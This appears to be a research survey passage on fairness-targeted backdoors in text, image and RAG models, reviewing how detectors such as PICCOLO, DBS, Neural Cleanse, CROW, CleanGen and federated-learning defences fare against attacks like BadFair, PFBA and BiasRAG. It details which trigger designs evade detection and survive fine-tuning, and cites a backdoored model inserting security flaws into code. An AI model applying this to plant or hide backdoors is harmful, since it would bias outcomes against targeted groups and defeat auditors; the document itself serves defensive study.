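A defender who draws 20 examples at random is unlikely to get 15 or more from the target group. The probability is about 2% if the group makes up half of the population and about four in a million if it makes up a quarter. When the group is small, the sample may contain none of its members. This happens in about 12% of samples if the group makes up 10% of the population, and in about 36% if it makes up 5%. A search on one of these samples has almost no chance of finding the backdoor.

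Real samples are rarely random, however. A hospital whose patients mostly have dark skin would test a downloaded skin model on images of the group the attacker meant to harm, while a hospital with mostly light-skinned patients could run the same test on it and find nothing.

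## What have detection experiments found?

Researchers have discussed how a group-conditioned trigger could evade detection far more than they have tested whether it does. Outside federated learning, only one published experiment appears to have run unmodified detectors on models with a fairness-targeted backdoor and reported how many they caught. Xue and colleagues tested PICCOLO and DBS, the two trigger-inversion methods for text, on their own attack, BadFair. Each missed more than 80% of the backdoored models.

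### PICCOLO and DBS against BadFair

The experiment also included two ordinary backdoors, RIPPLES and Syntactic. Syntactic, a 2021 attack, uses a grammatical structure as its trigger, so the attacker paraphrases a sentence to include, for example, an attributive clause. For each of the three attacks, Xue and colleagues trained 50 clean and 50 backdoored RoBERTa models on the Jigsaw comments. They gave each detector 40 clean comments, 20 per class, and followed the settings in its published code. The detector then labelled each model as clean or backdoored.

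| Attack | Detector | Backdoored models caught (of 50) | Detection rate, with 95% interval | False alarms (of 50) | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | PICCOLO | 49 | 98% (90–100%) | 2 | 0.97 |
| RIPPLES | DBS | 50 | 100% (93–100%) | 1 | 0.99 |
| Syntactic | PICCOLO | 45 | 90% (79–96%) | 1 | 0.94 |
| Syntactic | DBS | 46 | 92% (81–97%) | 0 | 0.96 |
| BadFair | PICCOLO | 6 | 12% (6–24%) | 2 | 0.54 |
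| BadFair | DBS | 9 | 18% (10–31%) | 1 | 0.58 |

The intervals are calculated from the counts using Wilson's method, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a proportion. The highest plausible detection rate for BadFair is 31%, and the lowest for an ordinary backdoor is 79%, so chance does not explain the difference.

Running both detectors would not have helped much. PICCOLO caught six of the 50 BadFair models and DBS caught nine, so together they caught between nine and 15. Xue and colleagues don't report how many models both detectors caught.

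Xue and colleagues had an interest in low detection scores because they were presenting the attack. However, both detectors caught at least 90% of ordinary backdoors on the same data with the same network, which badly configured detectors would not have done. This control makes the result much more convincing than a claim of evasion alone.

### Why 0.54 is close to a coin toss

Detection accuracy counts clean and backdoored models together. When there are equally many of each, it is the average of two rates:

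$$\text{detection accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of backdoored models caught} + \text{share of clean models passed}}{2}$$

For PICCOLO on BadFair, the score is (0.12 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.54, and nearly all of it comes from the clean models. A detector that passed every model without examining it would score 0.50, and tossing a coin for each model would score the same on average. Over 100 models, coin tossing would score between 0.40 and 0.60 about 95% of the time, a range that includes both 0.54 and 0.58.

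Coin flips would have flagged about half of the clean models, but PICCOLO flagged only two and DBS only one. Both detectors passed nearly every model, clean or backdoored, and their few alarms probably reflect a weak but real signal. If DBS had raised its ten alarms at random, at least nine would have landed on backdoored models less than 1% of the time. The evidence for PICCOLO is weaker, because random alarms would do at least as well as its six correct out of eight about 13% of the time. But across all three comparisons PICCOLO raised only five false alarms on 150 clean models, a rate of 3.3%, so its 12% detection rate on BadFair is probably more than luck.

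For a defender, the practical question is how much a pass is worth. Suppose that 1% of the models on a sharing site had a backdoor like BadFair, and a company scanned 10,000 of them with PICCOLO:

- PICCOLO would catch 12 of the 100 backdoored models and raise about 396 false alarms, so only 3% of its alarms would be correct.
- Of the 9,592 models that passed, 88 would have a backdoor. The risk for a model that passed would be 0.92%, hardly less than the 1% before the scan.
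- If the backdoors were like RIPPLES instead, only two would remain among the models that passed, a risk of 0.02%.

All these figures describe the detectors at one alarm threshold. Xue and colleagues report the detectors' verdicts but not the underlying scores, so the BadFair models may have looked exactly like clean ones or may have scored just below the threshold. In the second case, a defender could lower the threshold and catch many more with a few extra false alarms. Tang and colleagues' comparison at a fixed catch rate avoids this problem.

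### The group condition or the adjusted trigger?

Unlike both ordinary attacks, BadFair uses cover samples to tie its trigger to one group, and Xue and colleagues also adjusted the trigger words to strengthen the attack. Either change could have hidden the backdoor. Trigger design alone can defeat trigger inversion. In *Checkerboard* (2026), Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices of only 0.96 and 1.12 to models with an ordinary backdoor whose trigger is a faint pattern covering the whole image.

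Xue and colleagues built two versions of the attack that could have separated these effects, but they report no scan of either. One combined cover samples with an unadjusted trigger. The other used a sentence structure as the trigger, which their adjustment method cannot change. This second version worked on 79.3% of the target group and 32.2% of the non-target group. Scanning it alongside the Syntactic models in the table would have isolated the group condition fairly well, because both use the same type of trigger.

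Some indirect evidence suggests that the group condition matters more. With groups of equal size, adjusting the trigger increased the share of comments it worked on from 52% to 56%, which should make the search slightly easier. PICCOLO and DBS also caught at least 90% of the Syntactic models, which have no trigger word to recover, so they can notice a backdoor without finding the exact trigger. An unusual choice of words alone should therefore not prevent detection. Neither argument is conclusive. For instance, the adjustment might select words that clean models also react to, which would make the backdoored models stand out less.

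### One dataset, one network, two classes

The main results for BadFair cover nine combinations of three datasets and three language models, but the detectors were run on only one. The untested combinations include all those with AgNews, a set of news articles in four topics, where the triggered bias was much larger, between 76.5 and 79.3 points. They also include all those with Llama-3, an eight-billion-parameter model on which Xue and colleagues trained only the final classification layer. A backdoor confined to that layer might leave different traces from one spread through the whole network, and no one has checked whether the detectors can find it.

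The result is also limited because the Jigsaw models have only two classes. The attacker's target class is "harmless", so the trigger only has to make the model misclassify toxic comments, and the detector has 20 of those. AgNews has four topics, so the detector could use articles from three other classes and would have more members of the target group to learn from. The Jigsaw result therefore doesn't show how PICCOLO or DBS would do on AgNews.

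Text may also offer a way to detect these backdoors that images don't. Xue and colleagues identified the target group in AgNews by keywords related to Asia, such as country names and politicians. A detector that searches for several words at once could in principle find a trigger word and a group word that together might change the predicted class of articles on any topic. On Jigsaw, the word "Jewish" could serve as the group word, but detectors evidently did not find such combinations often enough for this to help.

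The confidence intervals describe only how much the detection rate might vary among models like the 50 tested. Xue and colleagues don't explain how those models differed. If all 50 had the same trigger and target group and differed only in the randomness of training, the test covered a single attack, and the detection rate for another trigger or group could lie well outside the intervals.

### What Zheng and colleagues tested

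The evidence for images is thinner. In the introduction to *TrojFair*, Zheng and colleagues write that conventional detection techniques "cannot detect" their attack, citing Neural Cleanse and ABS, and in the conclusion they call it resilient against backdoor detectors. The December 2023 version of the paper reports no results for either method in its standard form, only for a version of Neural Cleanse modified to search group by group.

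BadFair's introduction makes a nearly identical claim and cites four techniques, two of which Xue and colleagues tested. All three researchers had helped develop one of the others, SSL-Cleanse, a detector for models trained without labels.

Zheng and colleagues may well be right about Neural Cleanse, which missed nearly all of Tang and colleagues' source-specific backdoors. But even a recorded failure would need a control to mean much:

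- The face classifier has only five classes, where the outlier test is unreliable for any backdoor. A fair test would also run Neural Cleanse on the ordinary backdoor that Zheng and colleagues planted in the same network.
- Their skin example shows a model that chooses between benign and malignant. If the tested model had only those two classes, the outlier test would pass every backdoor, with or without a group condition.
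- They also tried a trigger that blends into the entire image, which raised the triggered bias on faces from 49.63 to 69.13 points. Neural Cleanse already struggles with large triggers, so a miss there could have more to do with size than with groups.

The lesion dataset ISIC, with eight conditions, would have been the best of the three for testing Neural Cleanse.

### FABLE: an argument in place of a test

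*FABLE* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that detect abusive language. It adds a trigger word to harmless comments associated with a minority group and relabels them as abusive. Unlike BadFair, it uses no cover samples and aims to lower the model's accuracy as well as its fairness. The paper explains the trigger partly as noise that skews the model against the group, so some of the damage probably appears on comments without the trigger. That would make FABLE a mixture of a backdoor and always-on fairness poisoning.

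Liang and colleagues ran no backdoor detector on their attack, FABLE. They argue in a short discussion that it is difficult to detect, because human review would be expensive and a defender who doesn't know the attack strategy would be unlikely to use a grammar checker. They also write that existing defences struggle with triggers in text. Xue and colleagues' experiment contradicts this for at least one attack, RIPPLES, which is among those that Liang and colleagues compare with FABLE. PICCOLO caught 49 of the 50 RIPPLES models, and DBS caught all 50.

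FABLE might be fairly easy to detect. Without cover samples, its trigger may well work on everyone, and trigger inversion is good at detecting such triggers. No one has tested this.

An accuracy check would already raise suspicion. The table shows results for a BERT-based classifier and for a version trained to reduce bias, which Liang and colleagues regard as a kind of defence. The positive label for the statistical parity difference is "abusive". All figures are percentages or percentage points.

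| Dataset | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Parity difference before | Parity difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | BERT | 73.55 | 65.18 | 1.49 | 2.02 |
| Jigsaw | BERT with debiasing | 72.69 | 64.94 | 1.06 | 10.25 |
| Sexist tweets | BERT | 89.02 | 83.76 | 6.55 | 8.30 |
| Sexist tweets | BERT with debiasing | 87.25 | 75.16 | 10.75 | 19.22 |

Accuracy fell by 5 to 12 points. On Jigsaw, 72.6% of the comments were harmless, so a model that labelled every comment harmless would have been more accurate than any of the poisoned models. Even the clean models were barely more accurate than that, which makes them a poor baseline for measuring an attack. The debiased models were no safer. On Jigsaw, the debiased model's parity difference rose almost tenfold, while the ordinary model's rose by half a point.

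### BiasRAG: filters around the model

A chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents and uses what it finds to write its answer. To match questions with documents, a component called the query encoder turns each question into a list of numbers. *Your RAG is Unfair* (Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) describes BiasRAG, an attack on both the encoder and the document collection. The attacker publishes a backdoored encoder for others to download and later plants biased documents where the victim's system will collect them. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, classifies BiasRAG as a backdoor in the retriever.

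The attack is meant to make the chatbot answer with stereotypes or insults when a question about the target group contains the trigger. Bagwe and colleagues count a success when the answer contains a word from a prepared list, and they subtract the successes of a clean system. In their main experiment, the success rate was 90.05% for triggered questions about the target group and 6.92% for those about other groups. These rates are not comparable with the attack success rates of classifiers. The published list of stereotype words is also very broad and includes "kind", "modern" and "working", which could easily appear in a harmless answer.

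Bagwe and colleagues tested three filters that act on the questions and documents, but did not scan the encoder or the language model for a backdoor.

| Defence | Attack success, target group (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.20 ± 1.20 |
| Rewriting the question | 60.80 ± 5.10 |
| Filtering the data | 62.55 ± 2.33 |
| Filtering out text with high perplexity | 57.23 ± 8.32 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Filtering by perplexity tends to remove gibberish, but the attack is designed to produce fluent documents. None of the filters had an effect distinguishable from the variation between runs.

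Without a defence, the attack succeeded 59.20% of the time in this test, about 31 points below the main result, and Bagwe and colleagues don't explain why. They report the same rate in another experiment, where they left out the backdoored encoder and relied on planted documents alone. The filters may therefore have been tested against only the planted documents. The appendix gives slightly different figures for the filter test, such as 61.29% for data filtering. The results show that three simple filters failed to stop some version of BiasRAG, but not whether a detector could find the backdoor in the encoder.

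Answering that question with PICCOLO or DBS would have required changing them, because they search for words that push a classifier towards one class, and a query encoder has no classes. A detector would have to search for words that move the encoder's outputs for unrelated questions closer together. The group condition would also weaken this signal, because the encoder is trained to ignore the trigger in questions about other groups.

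Lower retrieval quality might be a simpler warning sign. On questions without an active backdoor, the clean encoder found the right document among its top five results 90.22% of the time and the backdoored one 82.19%. The gap is suggestive at best, because each figure has a spread of four to five points, and a customer who downloaded only the backdoored encoder would have nothing to compare it with.

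### No independent replication

No other research group appears to have rerun the BadFair experiment or tested standard detectors on the other attacks. Luo and Shu adapted TrojFair for their comparison, but they used spectral signatures to reduce the bias and did not report how reliably the method identifies a poisoned model. BadFair and TrojFair come from overlapping teams, so neither independently confirms the other's finding that standard methods fail.

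A second test of BadFair would not need much compute. Training one RoBERTa model took about two hours on Jigsaw and 0.4 hours on the Twitter dataset, on a single consumer graphics card. A test with 50 clean and 50 backdoored Twitter models would therefore need about 40 hours of training, plus scanning time. BiasRAG is harder to check because Bagwe and colleagues withheld the full code to prevent misuse, although they may give verified researchers access.

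## What have removal experiments found?

Researchers have tested removal methods on fairness-targeted backdoors even less than they have tested detectors. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) left open whether defences against attacks on accuracy also help against attacks on fairness. Work on repairing models can still treat backdoors and unfairness as separate tasks. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), for example, tests one repair method on each.

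Outside federated learning, the main evidence comes from Luo and Shu, who designed an attack called PFBA to survive further training and then tried to remove it. They had an interest in showing that it survives.

### Further training on clean data

Customers who continue training a downloaded model could weaken a backdoor without intending to. Luo and Shu tested this on LLaVA, a seven-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. They planted three backdoors, PFBA and adapted versions of TrojFair and BadFair, and then trained the model for two more rounds. For the skin lesions in HAM10000, each round used images of different parts of the body. For CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, each round used a different view.

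The target group was women for skin lesions and men for X-rays. The updates in the table used LoRA, a common method that freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and accuracies were measured after the second update.

| Data | Attack | Triggered bias at release | After first update | After second update | Target group, clean | Target group, triggered | Non-target group, clean | Non-target group, triggered |
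|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | PFBA | 49.16 | 30.04 | 30.90 | 96.10 | 62.34 | 95.49 | 93.23 |
| Skin | TrojFair | 64.30 | 16.20 | 8.82 | 97.40 | 84.42 | 97.74 | 93.23 |
| Skin | BadFair | 55.65 | 9.50 | 6.40 | 97.20 | 86.10 | 97.60 | 92.50 |
| X-rays | PFBA | 22.73 | 16.96 | 14.42 | 59.09 | 48.13 | 53.88 | 62.55 |
| X-rays | TrojFair | 34.10 | 10.84 | 5.70 | 57.38 | 29.05 | 55.86 | 34.75 |
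| X-rays | BadFair | 32.05 | 6.30 | 2.60 | 56.90 | 30.50 | 55.20 | 33.10 |

On skin lesions, two ordinary updates cut the triggered bias of TrojFair and BadFair by more than 85%. PFBA kept about three-fifths of its initial gap, although the updates repaired much of its damage. The model's accuracy on triggered images of women rose from 11.31% at release to 62.34% after the second update. Two other update methods that aim to limit forgetting, O-LoRA and SEFE, gave similar results. PFBA's final gap on skin lesions was 27.55 points with O-LoRA and 32.95 points with SEFE.

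These gaps were measured on few images. The percentages for PFBA and TrojFair are consistent with a final skin test of 77 women and 133 men. PFBA clearly left a gap, since its 30.90 points have a margin of error of about 12 points, but TrojFair's gap of 8.82 points has a margin of about 9 and could be chance. The difference of 5.4 points between the three update methods amounts to three images of women and two of men.

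The test images also seem to have changed from round to round. The figures at release are consistent with a test set of 168 women and 258 men, and those after the first update with 193 women and 150 men. Luo and Shu therefore probably tested each version of the model on the body parts it had just learned. If so, the fall from 49.16 to 30.90 points reflects both a weaker backdoor and different images, and the results don't show how well the trigger still works on images of the back and abdomen, which the attacker used to plant it.

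### A small gap can hide a working trigger

Luo and Shu say TrojFair and BadFair had low clean bias after the updates because their backdoors were completely erased, but their X-ray results contradict this. After the second update, TrojFair's trigger still lowered accuracy by 28 points for men and 21 points for women, and BadFair's lowered it by 26 and 22 points. The triggered bias was small because the triggers now harmed both groups about equally.

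PFBA left a larger gap on the same X-rays but did less harm. Its trigger lowered accuracy by 11 points for men and raised it by almost 9 points for women. A defender who measured only triggered bias would judge the TrojFair model better repaired, even though its trigger did far more harm to patients of both sexes.

Some of this loss may not come from a backdoor. A pattern strong enough to serve as a trigger can also cause errors in a clean model, and Luo and Shu don't report how a clean model performs on triggered images. That control would separate the backdoor's effect from that of the added noise.

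The claim of erasure is closer to the truth on skin lesions. After the second update, TrojFair's trigger lowered accuracy for women by 13 points, compared with 72 at release. It also lowered accuracy for men by 4.5 points, although it had not lowered it at release.

### Further training can widen the gap

The outcome also depended on the model. Luo and Shu planted PFBA in two smaller models that handle images and text, Qwen2.5-VL with three billion parameters and DeepSeek-VL with 1.3 billion. The table shows the triggered bias, in percentage points, on skin lesions with LoRA updates.

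| Model | At release | After first update | After second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 49.16 | 30.04 | 30.90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.55 | 11.93 | 16.54 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 12.03 | 42.52 | 69.78 |

In DeepSeek-VL, the accuracy gap between triggered images of men and women grew almost sixfold. The published totals are consistent with accuracy of about 24% for women and 36% for men at release, and 4% and 74% after the second update. The trigger at first badly reduced accuracy for both groups. Further training on clean images apparently repaired the damage for men but not for women, which made the backdoor much more selective.

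The backdoor in Qwen2.5-VL remained close to an ordinary one throughout. After the second update, the model's totals were consistent with accuracies of 0% for women and 16.54% for men when the trigger was present, compared with 54.29% overall without it. The 16.54-point gap between men and women greatly understates the harm, because the trigger breaks the model for nearly everyone.

On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the triggered bias was higher after the second update than at release in all three models. In DeepSeek-VL, it rose from 2.87 to 22.59 points. A change in test images may explain part of the increase, since the last round used photographs of people who were older or wearing hats.

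### Evidence from ordinary backdoors

Other researchers have also found that further training weakens simple backdoors, but not those designed to survive it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) presents an attack on language models in which the attacker chooses the trigger so that the customer's training reinforces the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* reports that, in models that learn new classes over time, existing attacks weakened substantially but the paper's own attack did not. Both papers, like Luo and Shu's, promote a new attack and use older ones as a baseline, so the researchers had little reason to make the older attacks look durable.

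Simple backdoors don't always fade with further training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes the *Sleeper Agents* experiments by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which a backdoor made a language model insert security flaws into code. The backdoor stayed active through training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Fine-tuning also seems less likely to remove a backdoor when the new data resembles the original training data. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) plants triggered behaviours for useful purposes, such as safety controls, and then fine-tunes the models. The behaviours often survived training on general instructions, which resembled the original data, but some weakened after training on program code. Luo and Shu saw a hint of the same pattern when they evaluated PFBA on HIBA, a skin-lesion collection from Argentina,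 where LLaVA's triggered bias never exceeded 6.77 points. They suggest that training on unfamiliar data may disrupt the backdoor more than training on similar data. A hospital is likely to fine-tune on similar data, because it chooses a medical model to use on medical images.

### Spectral signatures and fine-pruning against PFBA

Luo and Shu then tested two deliberate defences, both from 2018, at each of the three stages. Spectral signatures deletes suspicious training examples, and fine-pruning deletes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data and then retrains the rest. The table shows their results for women, the target group, and for the gap between groups, in percentages or percentage points.

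| Stage | Defence | Attack success, target group | Triggered bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | None | 63.7 | – |
| Release | Spectral signatures | 57.7 | 7.7 |
| After second update | None | 94.8 | 14.6 |
| After second update | Spectral signatures | 89.6 | 16.1 |
| After second update | Fine-pruning, 30% | 76.6 | 5.7 |

Spectral signatures made almost no difference. On test sets of the sizes above, the drop amounts to 10 of 168 images at release and 4 of 77 after the second update. The gap between groups was slightly larger than without a defence.

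The filter also doesn't suit the attack scenario in Luo and Shu. The customer never sees the poisoned data, so only the attacker could have run the filter at release. During later updates, the customer's own data should contain no poisoned examples, so the filter could delete only clean ones. The test would suit a company that trained its own model on a poisoned dataset.

Luo and Shu write that they poisoned 10% of the training data "at each stage". Taken literally, this means the customer's data was poisoned too, and PFBA would have survived partly because the model kept relearning it. But the later updates probably used clean data. Luo and Shu also state that the attacker has no access to the customer's data, and the older attacks would probably not have faded if the model had relearned them at every update.

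Fine-pruning did more. After the second update, the model labelled 59 of 77 triggered images of women as melanoma, down from 73. Luo and Shu call their 30% pruning aggressive, but that is low for this method. When Liu and colleagues introduced it, they had to remove 68% to 82% of a layer's neurons before ordinary backdoors collapsed. Defenders usually keep pruning until accuracy on clean inputs starts to fall, but Luo and Shu don't mention clean accuracy after pruning when they discuss their results. A defender might have been able to prune much further.

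Fine-pruning cut triggered bias from 14.6 to 5.7 points, making the model's errors more equal between women and men, but it left the trigger working. If the model still called 76.6% of women's triggered images melanoma, it could be right about only the other 23.4% and any real melanomas among the 76.6%. A gap of 5.7 points then means that the model was also wrong about most triggered images of men.

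### Which model did the defences protect?

The undefended gap of 14.6 points doesn't match the 30.90 points that Luo and Shu report for LLaVA after the second update. They don't name the model used in the defence tests, but it was probably not LLaVA with the standard LoRA updates. That LLaVA model classified 48 of the 77 triggered images of women correctly. If it had also labelled 73 of the 77 as melanoma, at least 44 would have had to be real melanomas, yet most lesions in HAM10000 are harmless moles.

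Qwen2.5-VL fits better. Its gap after the second update was 15.04 to 16.54 points, depending on the update method, and its trigger made nearly all predictions for women wrong. If the defence tests used Qwen2.5-VL, they show how the two methods perform against a backdoor that barely distinguishes between groups. In that case, nobody has reported how they perform against the selective backdoor in LLaVA, Luo and Shu's main example.

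The choice of model also affects the paper's conclusion that a fairness audit could still flag a 5.7-point gap. With 77 women and 133 men, a gap of that size is within the margin of error. At release, LLaVA's gap on clean images was 8.35 points, only slightly above its margin of error of about 7.6. After one LoRA update, the clean gap was only 0.74 points, so a hospital that waited to audit its own updated version would have found almost no gap on clean images.

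### Replaying old data

A common way to stop a model from forgetting is replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier rounds into each new round of training. Luo and Shu tested it on images of skin lesions with a 25% store of old data. After the second update, the trigger still worked on more than 98% of images of women. The triggered bias was 71.29 points, compared with 58 to 69 points for LoRA and the other methods that train only small additions. They conclude that replay strengthens the backdoor because it reinforces what the model learned early on, including the backdoor.

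The reasoning is plausible, but it is also unclear which model produced these numbers. Luo and Shu write that the test used LLaVA, but the results seem closer to DeepSeek-VL's. Elsewhere in the paper, the gap is 27.55 to 32.95 points for LLaVA and 69.78 to 70.54 for DeepSeek-VL. Accuracy on clean images also fits DeepSeek-VL better. With replay, it was 70.55% after the first update, somewhat above DeepSeek-VL's 63% to 65% with the other methods and far below LLaVA's 94%. According to the figure's caption, replay improves clean accuracy, which would be true only of DeepSeek-VL.

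If the model was DeepSeek-VL, replay widened the gap by 1.5 points compared with LoRA, which is equivalent to two images of men. The result would still show that replay doesn't remove PFBA, but it would hardly show that replay makes the backdoor stronger.

The source of the stored examples also matters. A customer who downloaded the model could replay only their own data. If the store included examples from the stage when the attacker planted the backdoor, some may have carried the trigger, and replaying those would have taught the model the backdoor again. Luo and Shu don't say whether the store included such examples.

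### Removing topic bias from a chatbot

PFBA has not been tested against CROW or CleanGen, the two newer defences for language models. The closest evidence concerns a different kind of bias. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, planted backdoors that made Meta's Llama-2 write more negatively or positively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. They did not propose a new attack or defence of their own, and they assumed a malicious publisher who could poison 5% to 100% of the training examples.

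Two of the attacks, CBA and EmbedX, use trigger words. In the other three, the topic is the trigger, so any question about Joe Biden would activate the backdoor. VPI trains the model on biased answers written by GPT-4, SFT fine-tunes it on its own biased answers, and DPO trains it to prefer biased answers to its usual ones.

Das and colleagues had the model GPT-5-nano rate how negative each answer was from 0 to 10, then divided the ratings by 10. The untampered Llama-2 scored 0.13. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and the untampered model scored 0.46. The table shows averages for the negative backdoors in the seven-billion-parameter model.

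| Attack | Negativity, no defence | After CROW | With CleanGen | Exam score, no defence | After CROW | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| VPI | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| SFT | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| DPO | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

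The last two exam scores with CleanGen are recalculated from the individual results, because Das and colleagues print an average of 0.24 for both even though every individual result lies between 0.44 and 0.47.

CROW, which fine-tunes the model so that its internal states change smoothly from layer to layer, removed most of the bias caused by three of the five attacks. It failed completely against VPI, the strongest. In one version of VPI, where the attacker poisoned all the training examples and joined biased text to normal answers, negativity about Joe Biden rose from 0.45 before CROW to 0.67 afterwards. CROW worked against SFT and DPO, which also have no trigger word, so the lack of one doesn't explain the failure.

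CROW also made the models less capable. The DPO model fell to 0.29 on an exam where guessing scores 0.25. Das and colleagues give no result for CROW on an untampered Llama-2, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from CROW itself and how much from removing something entangled with the backdoor.

CleanGen brought all five attacks back to about the normal level without lowering the exam score. It needs more computing power because it compares the suspect model's words with those of a second model, and both must be in memory at once. But the test was close to ideal for the defender, because the second model was the original Llama-2 from which the attackers had built the backdoored version. A defender who had that model and knew it was clean could use it instead.

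The backdoors that made answers more positive were weak from the start, with average scores of 0.11 to 0.15 against the normal 0.13. Trying to remove them could do harm, and in one case CROW raised the negativity of answers about abortion from 0.15 to 0.36.

### How topic bias differs from group unfairness

Das and colleagues measured the tone of answers about a subject. Every user who asks about Joe Biden gets the same slant, whatever their group. PFBA and BadFair instead make a model err more often for some groups than for others. A chatbot could write hostile text about a politician while being equally accurate for men and women, and a skin-lesion model could misdiagnose women more often than men without expressing an opinion about them.

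Topic triggers and group-conditioned triggers also differ in how easy they are to notice. When the topic is the trigger, an auditor who asks about it sees the bias immediately, as with always-on fairness poisoning. A group-conditioned trigger works only when it appears together with a member of the target group. CBA is the closest to this, because it activates only when several trigger words appear in different parts of the prompt. Both defences largely removed CBA's bias, but that bias was small to begin with, and recognising a second word is probably simpler for a model than recognising a person's sex in a photograph.

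CleanGen's success with tone might not carry over to diagnoses, because its threshold lets through wrong answers that are also fairly likely under the second model, such as melanoma for an ambiguous mole.

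## Do defences in federated learning notice the attack?

Federated defences stop some of the damage from fairness attacks, but researchers have tested them almost entirely on always-on attacks. Nobody appears to have tested them on a group-conditioned trigger.

In federated learning, many parties, such as hospitals, banks or phone users, train one model together without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of these parties, called clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns the changed parameters, which the server combines into a new model. The server never sees the training examples, so it can't use filters such as activation clustering. A malicious client doesn't need to break in, because sending updates is its normal role.

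### What the server can check

The standard way to combine updates is federated averaging (FedAvg):

$$w^{\text{next}} = w + \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,(w_i - w)$$

Here $w$ is the current model, $w_i$ is client $i$'s version, $n_i$ is the number of examples that client has, and $n$ is the total. The difference $w_i - w$ is the client's update. With ten clients of equal size, each update counts for a tenth. Near the end of training, when honest updates are small, an attacker who wants to replace the whole model must therefore send an update about ten times too large. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, describe this as model replacement. The standard defences look for this or other oddities:

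| Defence | What the server does | Assumption about a malicious update |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit (norm clipping) | Shrinks updates above a set size | It is unusually large |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each parameter | Its values are extreme |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest | Its values are extreme |
| Krum | Keeps only the update closest to its neighbours | It is far from the honest ones |
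| Multi-Krum | Averages several updates that Krum ranks highly | It is far from the honest ones |
| FLTrust | Compares each update with one trained on the server's own clean data | It points in a different direction |

Krum gives each update $\theta_i$ a score and keeps the one with the lowest:

$$\text{score}(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|^2$$

The set $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\theta_i$, where $n$ is now the number of clients and $f$ is the largest number that could be malicious. The server must know $f$ in advance, as *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) points out.

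Aggregation rules such as the median work well against crude attacks. If four honest clients want to change a parameter by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and an attacker sends 5.0, the plain average is 1.16 but the median is still 0.2. But an attacker who sends 0.3 looks like an honest client on that parameter. Some systems also use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the combined update, so the server can't compare clients, though it can still use simple measures such as size limits.

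### Un-Fair Trojan and rare inputs

*Un-Fair Trojan* (Furth, Khreishah and colleagues, 2022) describes a "targeted backdoor" against fairness, which implies a trigger. The paper reports that the attack raised demographic parity, another name for the statistical parity difference, by up to 30% without a significant drop in accuracy. The 30% could mean that the gap widened by 30 percentage points, or that it grew by 30% of its original size, which might be only a few points.

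It is also unclear how much control the attacker needs. Furth and colleagues present the attack as a threat to federated learning, but Rance and Svoboda (2023), in *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning*, list it among attacks on centralised models. Furth and colleagues' expanded version, *Unfair Trojan* (2025), repeats the 30% figure and calls for more robust defences. Neither version's abstract names a tested defence.

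Wang and colleagues tested defences against a different kind of backdoor. Their attack makes the model misclassify inputs that are rare in the training and test data, such as photographs of one airline's planes. These inputs activate the backdoor without an added trigger. They report that the attack worked with only 0.5% to 1% of users malicious and withstood limits on update size, Krum and Multi-Krum. They warn that the errors could mainly affect small groups, such as people whose handwriting is uncommon in the training data, but in their examples they don't measure accuracy gaps between demographic groups.

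### EAB-FL

*EAB-FL* (Meerza and Liu, 2024) describes an always-on attack in which malicious clients train normally, then alter parameters that matter little to the main task so that the model does worse for one group. The attack also keeps each poisoned update close to the honest one the client would have sent.

On CelebA, where the model predicts whether a celebrity is smiling, the attack widened the gap in true positive rate between men and women from 23 to 41 points under plain averaging. Accuracy fell from 91% to 88%. Four methods designed to make federated models fairer started from smaller gaps, of 15 to 19 points, but did little to block the attack, which still added 14 to 17 points.

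Meerza and Liu then tried four defences on CelebA:

- SparseFed, which limits the size of updates, left a gap of more than 35 points.
- Krum sometimes rejected the poisoned updates, but the gap was still above 30 points in most cases.
- LoMar, which compares each update with its neighbours, did not detect the attack.
- FLDetector, which checks whether a client's updates match the server's predictions, did not detect it either.

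The number of attackers this took is uncertain. In Meerza and Liu's results table, the gap is 41 points when each participating client has a 10% chance of being malicious, but in their text it reaches 41 points as that chance rises to 30%.

### PFAttack

*PFAttack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes another always-on attack, this one on federated models that already include fairness corrections. The attacker retrains the model to recover the link between race and the outcome, which the corrections had weakened.

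The tests used 955,688 US census survey records, divided among 51 clients representing the 50 states and one further area. The model predicted either whether a person's income was above $50,000 or whether they had public health insurance, and half of the clients took part in each round. A single attacker, active only in the last two of 20 rounds, significantly widened the gap between white and non-white people. Accuracy rose because the attack undid fairness corrections that had reduced it. A server that selected updates by accuracy might therefore select the poisoned one.

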